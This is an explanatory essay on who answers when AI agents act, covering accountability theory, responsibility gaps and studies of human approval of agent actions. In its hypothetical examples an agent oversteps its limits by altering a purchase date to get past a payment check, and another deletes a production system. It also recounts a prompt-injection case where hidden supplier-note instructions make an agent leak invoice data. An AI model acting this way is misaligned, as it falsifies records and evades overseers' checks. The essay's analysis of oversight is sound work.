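# How accountability shifts when AI agents move from assisting work to executing it

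## What changes when software carries out the work

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that can change things outside it. Agents edit code, fill in web forms, change bookings and pay customers. Earlier AI products mostly provided assistance, in which the software proposes something and a person decides whether to act on it. In execution, the software performs the action itself. This shift creates an accountability problem, because the person who used to carry out the action and could explain it afterwards may never have seen it.

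In *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, Burke (2026) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual's warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Burke, a British civil servant, thinks that agents lengthen the chain back to a responsible person but do not remove it. Whether the longer chain is still useful depends on what accountability requires.

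### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a manager, a customer, a regulator or a court. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition applies equally to a shop clerk and her supervisor.

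Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress.

The definition excludes two things that people often call accountability: transparency and control, at least when control consists of orders, budgets and rules that direct conduct in advance. Open records help a forum but do not create one. A $100 limit on a clerk's refunds is a form of control, and she becomes accountable only if she must also explain to a supervisor why she refunded, say, $80. A company can therefore limit an agent and record its actions without requiring anyone to explain what it did.

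Responsibility and liability differ from accountability and from each other. A person is responsible for an action or outcome when their connection to it makes praise, blame or a duty to repair appropriate. Liability is a legal duty to pay, to repair or to undergo punishment. If a customer fools a careful clerk into giving a refund on a forged receipt, the clerk is accountable because her supervisor can ask her about the payment. But few people would blame her, and the law may make the customer liable for the loss. A manager who writes a careless refund rule and then leaves the company is still responsible for the rule, but his old employer can no longer call him in to explain it.

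### How an agent turns text into an action

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) contrast OpenAI's emphasis on completing tasks independently with Anthropic's emphasis on a model that directs its own process and use of tools. The feature that matters for accountability is the system's ability to change something in the world without a person making the change.

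A language model on its own only produces text. To do more, it needs tools, which are functions in other software that might look up an order or issue a refund. A tool call is an output that triggers a tool to run. For a refund, the call would name the payment tool and give an order number and an amount.

The call goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, credentials, limits, logs and stopping rules. The harness checks the call against the agent's permissions, the rules or credentials that determine what the agent may read, change, send or spend. The call may then reach a checkpoint, where a person or an automated check can stop a consequential action before it happens. If nothing stops the call, the payment system moves the money and the harness returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. Throughout, the harness records the agent's steps,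 tool calls and results in a trace.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, stress that none of these protections is part of the model. A model that tests well can still run in a harness that has overly broad credentials or places a checkpoint after the irreversible step. Several parties shape the outcome. The developer makes the model or the agent product. The deployer puts the agent to work and connects it to its own systems. The delegator gives the agent a task, and the overseer, often the same person, is responsible for watching it, approving its actions or stopping it.

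### One refund, handled two ways

An article in the trade outlet ITWeb describes an agent that reads a complaint, interprets the returns policy, refunds the customer and closes the case in seconds. The finance team later discovers that the purchase was outside the refund window and the item was never returned. A hypothetical example can show where the human decisions lie. A shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days, once the customer has returned them. On day 41, a customer asks for an $80 refund on a kettle she hasn't returned.

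When software only assists, it reads a customer's message and drafts a refund with an apology. A clerk then opens the order, compares the dates, looks for a returned parcel, and pays or refuses the refund.

| Human decision when a clerk pays | Who makes it | When | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the returns policy | Head of customer service | A year earlier | Past complaints and their cost |
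| Buy the drafting assistant | Head of customer service | Six months earlier | A trial and some sample drafts |
| Let this clerk refund up to $100 | Supervisor | At the end of her training | The clerk's work so far |
| Judge whether the claim meets the policy | Clerk | Minutes before payment | The complaint, the order, the returns record, the draft |
| Pay or refuse | Clerk | At the moment of payment | The same case |
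| Settle any dispute | Supervisor | Days later | The file, and the clerk's own explanation |

When the agent executes the work, it reads the message, interprets the policy and pays the $80 because the amount is below a limit a manager set three months ago.

| Human decision when the agent pays | Who makes it | When | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the returns policy | Head of customer service | A year earlier | Past complaints and their cost |
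| Build the model and the product's default settings | Developer's staff | Many months earlier | Test results, but none of the shop's customers |
| Choose the product and approve its use | Head of customer service | Three to five months earlier | The developer's documents and a trial |
| Write the agent's goal and instructions | Customer-service manager | Three months earlier | The policy and typical complaints |
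| Set the $100 limit | Customer-service manager | Three months earlier | Average refunds and past losses |
| Connect the order and payment systems | Engineer | Three months earlier | The systems, but no complaints |
| Decide which cases stop for a person | Manager and fraud team | Three months earlier | Known kinds of fraud |
| Decide what the trace keeps, and for how long | Engineer and privacy officer | Three months earlier | Storage costs and privacy rules |
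| Decide who can suspend the agent and who handles disputes | Customer-service manager | Three months earlier, if at all | Guesses about what might go wrong |
| Review the refunds | Finance analyst | A month later | Totals and a sample of cases |

The agent's refund involves more human decisions than the clerk's, but people make nearly all of them before the payment and none in the minutes around it. The decisions are also more general, since the manager decides how to handle all claims under $100 without considering the kettle claim itself. Seven people or teams now have a part in the outcome, up from three, and their parts are harder to see. The clerk's name is on her payment. But if the engineer connected the agent to the order system and not to the warehouse's record of returned parcels, the agent could not check for the kettle, and the payment record would not show that omission.

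One of the clerk's judgements, whether the complaint met the policy, is no longer made by a person. The model's output now determines it, although the people who wrote the policy and the instructions influenced that output.

People still make choices in six areas: the model, permissions, limits, checkpoints, logs and repair. The shop's choice of model affects how the agent tends to interpret an ambiguous complaint. Permissions determine which accounts and records the agent can access. Limits cap the damage, though less firmly than they seem to. As ITWeb points out, instructing an agent to respect a spending limit protects little if the payment system will accept a larger sum, and many small refunds can add up. Four hundred mistaken payments of $80 cost $32,000 without breaching a limit of $100 per payment. Checkpoints determine which cases a person sees in time to intervene, and logs determine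 what anyone can reconstruct later. Repair covers who can recover the money, correct an account or switch the agent off. It also includes contestation, which allows an affected person to challenge an action and have someone review it. Shi and DiFranzo trace single actions along a similar path, from permission to contestation.

### An older case of the same move

Governments went through a similar change with much simpler software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the Dutch student-grant office from the 1960s onwards. At first, officials knew many applicants personally and judged each case, not always fairly. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed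 a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law, the computer decided without them, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in this, because a decision made by software does not depend on whether an official sees a car outside the window. But discretion had passed to the designers and legal staff who turned the law into decision trees and decided what its vague terms meant. An administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) described system builders as the new front-line officials, although they never see an individual case. In the Netherlands, computers made 77% of decisions on child-benefit applications in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year.

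The comparison has limits. Bovens and Zouridis restricted their claim to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of cases, and Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar in which front-line discretion had been hidden rather than moved elsewhere. The software also differs. A grant system follows branches that somebody wrote, so a court can examine a branch and ask its designer to defend it. According to Burke, agents work out their own steps towards a goal, and nobody designed or approved those steps in advance. The shop's manager can defend the instructions she wrote, but she cannot point to a rule for refunding an unreturned kettle on day 41.

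Even before computers, outsiders struggled to work out who in a large organisation had contributed what to an outcome. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can respond: hold the organisation as a whole to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Holding the organisation to account works about as well when an agent handles a refund as when a clerk does, since the customer and the courts can still turn to the shop. Bovens considers judging individuals the fairest way to assign blame and punishment, but this approach is weakened most when agents carry out the work, because it depends on knowing who decided what.

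### Between assistance and execution

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range from assistance to execution into five levels according to the user's role. In the shop, a clerk acting as an *operator* runs the case herself and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft. As a *collaborator*, she shares the work with the agent and can take over its part. When she is a *consultant*, the agent leads and she gives it feedback and preferences. As an *approver*, she hears from it only when it gets stuck or needs her consent for an action. As an *observer*, she can only read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

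Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. If they are right, better software does not by itself explain why the clerk stopped seeing cases. Somebody chose that arrangement, and a forum can ask that person to explain the choice.

Two arrangements in the middle of the scale are easy to confuse. In one, a person must approve each action, such as a refund, so the agent waits if she is absent. In the other, she monitors the agent and can interrupt it, so each action goes ahead unless she objects in time. Requiring approval also has a weakness called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they must approve many actions, most of them harmless.

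A single agent can also operate at several points on the scale. ITWeb suggests letting a service agent draft replies on its own, pay refunds within set conditions, and refer disputed or larger claims to a manager. So it makes more sense to ask how much supervision each type of action gets than how autonomous the agent is.

Official guidance relies heavily on approval. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes making humans "meaningfully accountable" as defining checkpoints that require human approval. A checkpoint lets a person prevent an action, but by Bovens's definition she is accountable only if a forum can later ask her why she approved it.

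Conversely, someone may have to answer for an action they had no power over. Suppose finance finds the kettle refund and asks the customer-service manager, who set the limit, about it. To explain the payment, she needs a trace of what the agent read and did, and enough knowledge of refund work to judge it. To prevent it, she would have needed a checkpoint that caught claims with no returned parcel. To repair it, she needs the authority to recover the money and to change the agent before the next such complaint arrives. A company can name her as the accountable owner without giving her any of this. Wherever an agent takes over work, the company therefore needs to check whether the person who must answer for the agent's actions can still explain, prevent and repair them.

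## Theories of who is responsible for what an agent does

A company has to decide who should answer for an agent before it can equip that person to do so. Philosophers have mostly asked when it is fair to hold anyone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions: the person influenced the event, could know what might follow, and acted freely. The first two are harder to meet with agents, because the people who influence an agent's action do so well before it acts and often cannot tell what it will do.

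Two hypothetical mistakes by the shop's refund agent will help to test the theories. The first is the $80 kettle refund. In the second, the agent has permission to edit orders so that it can correct misspelt addresses. When the payment system rejects a late claim, the agent changes the purchase date on the order and tries again. The customer-service manager granted the permissions that allowed both actions but did not foresee either.

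### Many hands and blaming the computer

The problem of many hands, which Bovens discusses, got its name from a 1980 article on public officials by the political scientist Dennis Thompson. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only so far as they contributed to it.
2. In a large organisation, many people contribute to each outcome, and it is hard to tell who contributed what.
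3. So it is hard to tell who is responsible, even when the outcome is plainly wrong.

This makes responsible people hard to find, but it doesn't show that there are none. Two people may be responsible for the kettle refund. The engineer could have connected the warehouse's record of returned parcels, and the manager could have required a person to look at any claim without a confirmed return. Either step would have stopped the payment, so neither person can use the other's omission as an excuse.

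Better records would help with that version of the problem. The problem is harder when everyone acted sensibly. Suppose the engineer asked whether the agent needed any other records, and the manager said no because she reasonably believed that the order system showed returns. Both made reasonable mistakes, so neither is the culprit. NEBHE, a higher-education body in New England, warns that searching for one person to blame in such cases can scapegoat an individual and obscure the real problem. That leaves Bovens's option of holding the whole shop to account.

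In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose malfunctions killed and injured patients. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, summarise the other three barriers. Developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies can own software while denying responsibility for what it does.

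All three have obvious versions for agents, but they work better as descriptions of how people avoid answering than as excuses. One is the claim that errors are unavoidable. If the shop's trial showed one wrong refund in every 200, and the agent then handles 10,000 claims, the manager should expect about 50 wrong payments, even though she can't know which ones they will be. The more certain the errors are, the more clearly the person who puts the agent to work has accepted them. On this reasoning, her choice of permission makes her responsible for the kettle refund. It is less clear whether it also makes her responsible for the changed date, because the trial counted wrong refunds and nobody thought to count altered records.

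### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines create a deeper problem, in which there is no responsible person to find. He began with ordinary machines. If a machine behaves as its manual describes, its operator answers for the results. If a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver did not have enough control for that to be fair. Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

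1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can, even in principle, predict how it will behave.
3. So it is not fair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. Society would therefore face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

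His second premise needs some adjustment for current agents. Matthias was writing about machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, whereas many agents run on a model whose training has finished. The developer and the shop can test that model before they rely on it. An agent's individual actions are still hard to predict because, as Burke noted, nobody designs them in advance. But people can measure how often an agent makes mistakes and restrict what it can do.

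The first premise is also stricter than the standard people use elsewhere. A man who drives with worn brakes and hits a pedestrian is responsible because he could foresee hitting someone, even if he could not foresee whom. Similarly, the manager only needed to foresee that the agent would sometimes refund goods that nobody had returned, not that it would refund the kettle.

So the gap looks smaller than Matthias claimed, though the changed date may still fall into it. If nobody at the shop or the developer had reason to think that an agent would falsify a record to finish a task, nobody could have guarded against that specifically. Such a gap closes as people learn, because once a case becomes public, the next manager who grants the same permission knows or should know about the risk.

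Matthias later put more emphasis on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from his original argument, because a company that can predict harm and ignore the rules can't use its machine's unpredictability as an excuse.

### The person who takes the blame

People may blame somebody even when nobody is fairly responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

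One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut, and many later accounts attributed the accident to human error.

Elish makes one claim about whom people blame and another about whom they should blame. Experiments can test how often people single out the nearest human, but whether they are wrong to do so depends on how much control that human had. Suppose the shop makes a clerk approve every refund. If she has a few seconds for each and sees only the agent's own summary, she has very little control, and it would be a mistake to blame her for the kettle. If the screen shows that no parcel has arrived and she approves the refund anyway, she is at fault. She is equally close to the payment in both cases, so closeness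 cannot be what makes her responsible.

People who choose permissions can end up in a crumple zone too. If the agent product offers either full access to orders or none, the manager who selects full access has only weakly chosen to let the agent change dates. Her boss, who bought the product, and the developer, who built it that way, had more say. A permission is better evidence of responsibility when the person who granted it had real alternatives and enough information to compare them.

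### Four gaps and a standard for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. Matthias's argument mainly concerns one of them, the culpability gap.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Nobody had reason to expect the agent to change a date |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | The manager cannot say why a refund under her limit went out |
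| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | A tax office uses an agent and cannot tell a taxpayer why it refused her claim |
| Active responsibility | People with the awareness, ability and motivation to meet their duties in advance | The engineer never considers whether returned parcels are his concern |

The division is useful because closing one gap does not always close another. A complete trace might let the manager explain why the date changed without showing that anyone deserves blame for it. Firing her would place the blame on someone but would not explain the change.

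*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, denies that autonomous AI necessarily causes a responsibility gap and adds that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The second claim is plausible for blame, because nobody should be blamed if everyone took reasonable care. It is much less plausible for explanation, because the shop cannot prevent another changed date until someone works out how the first one happened.

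Santoni de Sio had earlier worked with Jeroen van den Hoven on meaningful human control, a standard for the control that people need over automated systems. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the standard has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is suitably placed to take moral responsibility for it.

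The kettle refund fails the tracking condition. The payment should have depended on whether the customer had returned the kettle, but it didn't, because the agent had no access to records of returned parcels. The $100 limit made the agent's behaviour track only the size of a claim. Tracing can also fail, despite the number of people involved, because the manager may understand refunds and the engineer may understand the agent without either knowing enough about both.

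A system can also respond well to immediate reasons and still miss the larger purpose. Mecacci's example is a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Agents are prone to the same failure because each step of a long task may look sensible on its own.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised a difficulty for the tracking condition. Some reasons, such as those against falsifying records, apply to everybody. Behaviour that tracks these reasons does not show whose control the agent is under, so tracking alone cannot identify who is responsible.

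Meaningful human control describes when it would be fair to hold someone responsible, but when its conditions are not met, it does not provide someone to hold responsible. Whoever put the agent to work without making sure that somebody understood it can still answer for that earlier decision, even if nobody can fairly be blamed for the changed date itself.

### The claim that there is no gap

Medsker and Virmani, in a July 2026 article for the Association for Computing Machinery's newsletter *AI Matters*, which AIhub reposted, reject the idea that an agent makes decisions of its own in any sense that matters for responsibility. Their case comes down to this:

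1. An agent acts only within the objectives, constraints and possible actions that people chose for it.
2. So whatever it does follows from people's choices.
3. People are responsible for what follows from their choices.
4. So people are responsible for whatever the agent does.

Their example is an agent that deletes a production environment, the live system that runs a company's services. They trace the deletion to the permissions a person set up. They argue that attributing it to "autonomous behavior" sounds like an explanation but doesn't identify who is responsible.

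This is right as a warning against stopping the inquiry too soon, but the words "follows from" are a problem. A permission can make an action possible without making it likely or giving anyone reason to expect it. When an employer gives a clerk a key and she steals from the till, she takes on responsibility for the theft. An agent cannot take on responsibility in that way, which helps Medsker and Virmani's case, but it doesn't follow that whoever granted the permission bears all the blame. Some harms are nobody's fault, as when a tree that looked healthy falls on a parked car.

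Blame for the changed date depends largely on why the agent could edit orders. If it needed to correct addresses and somebody let it change every field, that person was at fault for giving it more access than the job required, even if they never imagined it would change a date. If the order system offered no narrower access and nobody had reason to expect trouble, granting the permission helped cause the harm but isn't grounds for blame.

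The argument is also little help in identifying *which* people are responsible. The manager chose the permission, but the developer's staff trained the model without individually selecting each of its tendencies. Saying that "people" chose the conditions raises the problem of many hands again.

### When checking moves into the harness

Shi and DiFranzo look beyond the permission to the checks around it. They call their argument the reduced-supervision paradox:

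1. An agent is valuable largely because its user does not have to watch every step.
2. Someone or something must still establish whether its actions were justified.
3. So, as the user watches less, more of the checking moves into the harness.
4. The organisation that runs the harness controls what it checks and what other people can see.
5. So accountability depends increasingly on the harness. If it reveals only what the agent did, users have to find the mistakes after they can no longer stop them.

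The user saves time but depends more on a system that somebody else controls. Shi and DiFranzo describe two ways this can go wrong. First, a short summary can hide the step that mattered. A manager who read only "refund completed" would not learn that the date on the order had been changed. Second, the system that acts may also explain and check its own work. Even a separate model might approve the refund if it read the same altered order. An independent check would have to compare the order with another record, such as the bank's date for the original payment.

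Supervisors never watched every step of a clerk's work either, but they could question the clerk afterwards about what she had seen and why she had paid. A manager who asks an agent to explain itself gets another output from the system whose work is in doubt, so she needs evidence from elsewhere. Shi and DiFranzo accept the objection that many actions are too trivial to check, and would concentrate checks on actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. They support the wider argument with an audit of 63 public papers and documents, which can show what builders describe but not which controls they keep private.

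They distinguish access from authority. Access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. The refund agent had access to the purchase date but no authority to falsify it, and the manager did not approve the change merely by granting that access. The shop must answer for the mismatch between access and authority, and for having no check that could have caught it.

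This distinction matters most for people who never asked an agent to do anything. A traveller whose booking is part of someone else's order can lose a seat when that person's agent cancels it. The user's consent cannot settle what the company owes the traveller. More logging does not necessarily help, since a detailed trace is of little use to a traveller who cannot see it or use it to get the booking back. It may also expose the private data of customers and staff without giving any of them a remedy.

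### Answering without being to blame

Baum and colleagues start from the same loss of supervision and ask what a person can do about it in advance. Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent, and no single reply would show her the pattern.

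Anticipatory oversight is a proposed method with three phases. First, the leader sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to her. The agent then works within those terms. Afterwards, she reviews what it did across many cases, hears from the people affected, and revises the terms. She still intervenes during the work when a case meets one of the conditions for handing it back. The method therefore moves some oversight to before the agent acts and keeps the rest during and after the work.

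Baum and colleagues understand responsibility here as answerability, a duty to give reasons for one's conduct when someone entitled to an explanation asks for it. Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, describe a similar shift in recent work, towards the people whom a system's actions affect. In the research group, the neglected student could demand an answer. Blame becomes appropriate only if the leader can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The argument draws on earlier work by Maximilian Kiener, one of the co-authors:

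1. A person's role obliges her to guard against certain kinds of harm.
2. If she uses an agent in that role, she guards against them by setting, reviewing and revising the terms on which it works.
3. This gives her a chance to take precautions against a kind of harm, even when she cannot foresee the particular case.
4. Anyone who had that chance must answer when such harm occurs, whether or not she was at fault.

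The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject the last step. He thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that precautions are also a response to those reasons. A driver who has his brakes serviced months before anyone steps into the road is already responding to the reasons against hitting pedestrians.

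Kiener's reply is persuasive partly because he asks so little of the person. The leader may justify the agent's conduct, offer an excuse, or show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If she can do none of these, she can apologise. Although it would be unfair to punish her for something she could not foresee, asking her about it is hardly unfair. But answerability provides less than accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires the possibility of consequences. Baum and colleagues leave liability and compensation as separate questions.

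Under their theory, the shop's manager answers for the kettle refund, because her role included preventing wrong payments. She may also be to blame, since she could have given the agent terms for unreturned goods. The changed date is a harder case, because the result depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Her role probably included protecting customer records from false entries, but it might not have occurred to her to protect them from an agent that rewrites dates to get past a payment check. Almost any harm can be placed inside or outside somebody's role by describing it more broadly or more narrowly. Baum and colleagues rely on roles to set the boundary, but a job description written before the shop used the agent may not settle it.

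Baum and colleagues hold the software's provider answerable if the manager set reasonable terms and the software failed to follow them. The manager and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Their theory is therefore more likely to produce too many answerable people than too few, and the practical question is whom to ask first.

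Baum and colleagues' account does not yet cover most of what happens in a company. It deals with one person who supervises one or more agents. It leaves out cases in which several people share oversight or an institution is in charge, and both are true of the shop. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that written terms and regular reviews can produce documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. They conclude that organisations should not deploy a high-risk agent until the available technology allows effective oversight of it.

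### Who ought to answer and who can

These theories disagree more about who is to blame than about who should give an explanation. Matthias's argument, if it succeeds, protects the manager from blame for an action she could neither control nor predict. It does not excuse her from explaining to her boss why the agent could edit dates. A person who gives an agent a permission is answerable for that choice and for the kinds of harm she could expect it to allow. Blaming her for an action nobody foresaw requires some further fault, such as giving the agent access the job did not need or ignoring a warning.

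Theory can help settle who ought to answer for what an agent does, but it cannot establish whether they are able to. Baum and colleagues hold that the student is entitled to an answer even if the group leader cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed. That seems morally right, because otherwise people could escape their duties by keeping poor records, but it means that someone can owe an explanation she cannot give. Baum and colleagues accept that their method will fail in practice if it demands too much of a person without support. Whether the shop's manager can give the customer the explanation she owes for the changed date depends on whether she has the records, time and experience to do so.

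## Experiments on people who approve an agent's actions

The simplest way to keep a person accountable for an agent's actions is to require her to approve each consequential action at a prompt before the agent takes it. Unlike a manager who set a limit months earlier, she sees each action in time to stop it. Whether she has enough control to be accountable depends on how often she would stop a bad action. Researchers can measure this by mixing bad actions in with good ones.

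### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. The company hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

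The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic offers in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers or only the check blocked, and the remaining counts can be calculated from those figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

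Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so in this experiment a person reviewing commands after the check would have added very little protection.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly also reached more prompts, part of the decline could be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

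Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, which fatigue cannot explain. They were working in the study's test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer guarding her company's database might be more careful. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The comparison with the automated check needs more caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that the check would become the default. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the check here, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may well do better when they see only a few prompts that obviously matter, but this experiment did not test that.

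Each tester could have stopped the dangerous command, in the sense that the button worked. But if about 19 people in 20 approve such a command after 50 prompts, an approval is weak evidence that any one of them was unusually careless. Whoever decided to rely on the prompts can better foresee these mistakes than the person who makes them, just as the shop's manager could expect some wrong refunds without knowing which ones.

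### What the prompt leaves out

Some actions look harmless unless the overseer knows what came before, unlike the plainly dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows the user that the file contains the rows she told the agent not to share.

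To test how much the prompt matters, the researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and showed each of four versions to a different group of 20. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
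| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging them helped further. After statistical adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30 with either version. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

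Even the best of these rates is probably optimistic for ordinary work. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect approval out of habit to become the main danger in an office where nearly every request is harmless. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read as the short one, and a person who faces hundreds a day may stop reading them.

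Still, the experiment separates two kinds of mistaken approval. A volunteer who saw only a short description of the invoice request could not have known that it broke the rule. She is in the same position as the clerk who sees only the agent's own summary of a refund, and the person who designed the approval prompt is more accountable for the mistake than she is. A volunteer who had the log but skimmed it is easier to blame.

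Permission prompts in real products often display a command without its effects on the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, 31 of which involve such prompts. One such prompt is a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Approving more than the task required

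People may let an agent go beyond its task even when the prompts are clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language and included the amount, data or recipient involved.

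People who had to decide on all 18 actions still approved 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. They were selective, with about 88% letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if it is harmless, and a traveller might welcome the call. By agreeing to the call, she arguably gives the agent authority it lacked. She can also answer for it better than the volunteer who approved the invoice file could, because she knew what she was agreeing to.

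A second group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information). These rules are a small version of the advance terms that Baum and colleagues recommend, but the people who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

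The rules explain part of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unnecessary action and no necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and it was reasonable to keep their options open.

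It is unclear why the rule-writers were so lenient when it did appear, because Yan did not collect their reasons. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, including the group that blocked the least, so asking overseers whether they feel in control is a poor way to measure how much control they have.

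The study, including questionnaires, took participants about 11 minutes on average, and the simulated day involved no real money or messages. Yan recruited more people for the rule-writing group after the first round, but the original randomised sample gave a similar result.

The shop could easily make the same choice as these participants. If the customer-service manager writes a rule that large refunds must go to a clerk, she can be held accountable for sending them there. But she has not decided which large refunds the shop should pay, so the clerk will need other guidance.

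### Checking work that looks finished

An overseer may also have to accept or reject completed work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, which automated tests caught and a comment explained. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so it was wrong but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

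One silent defect was in code meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

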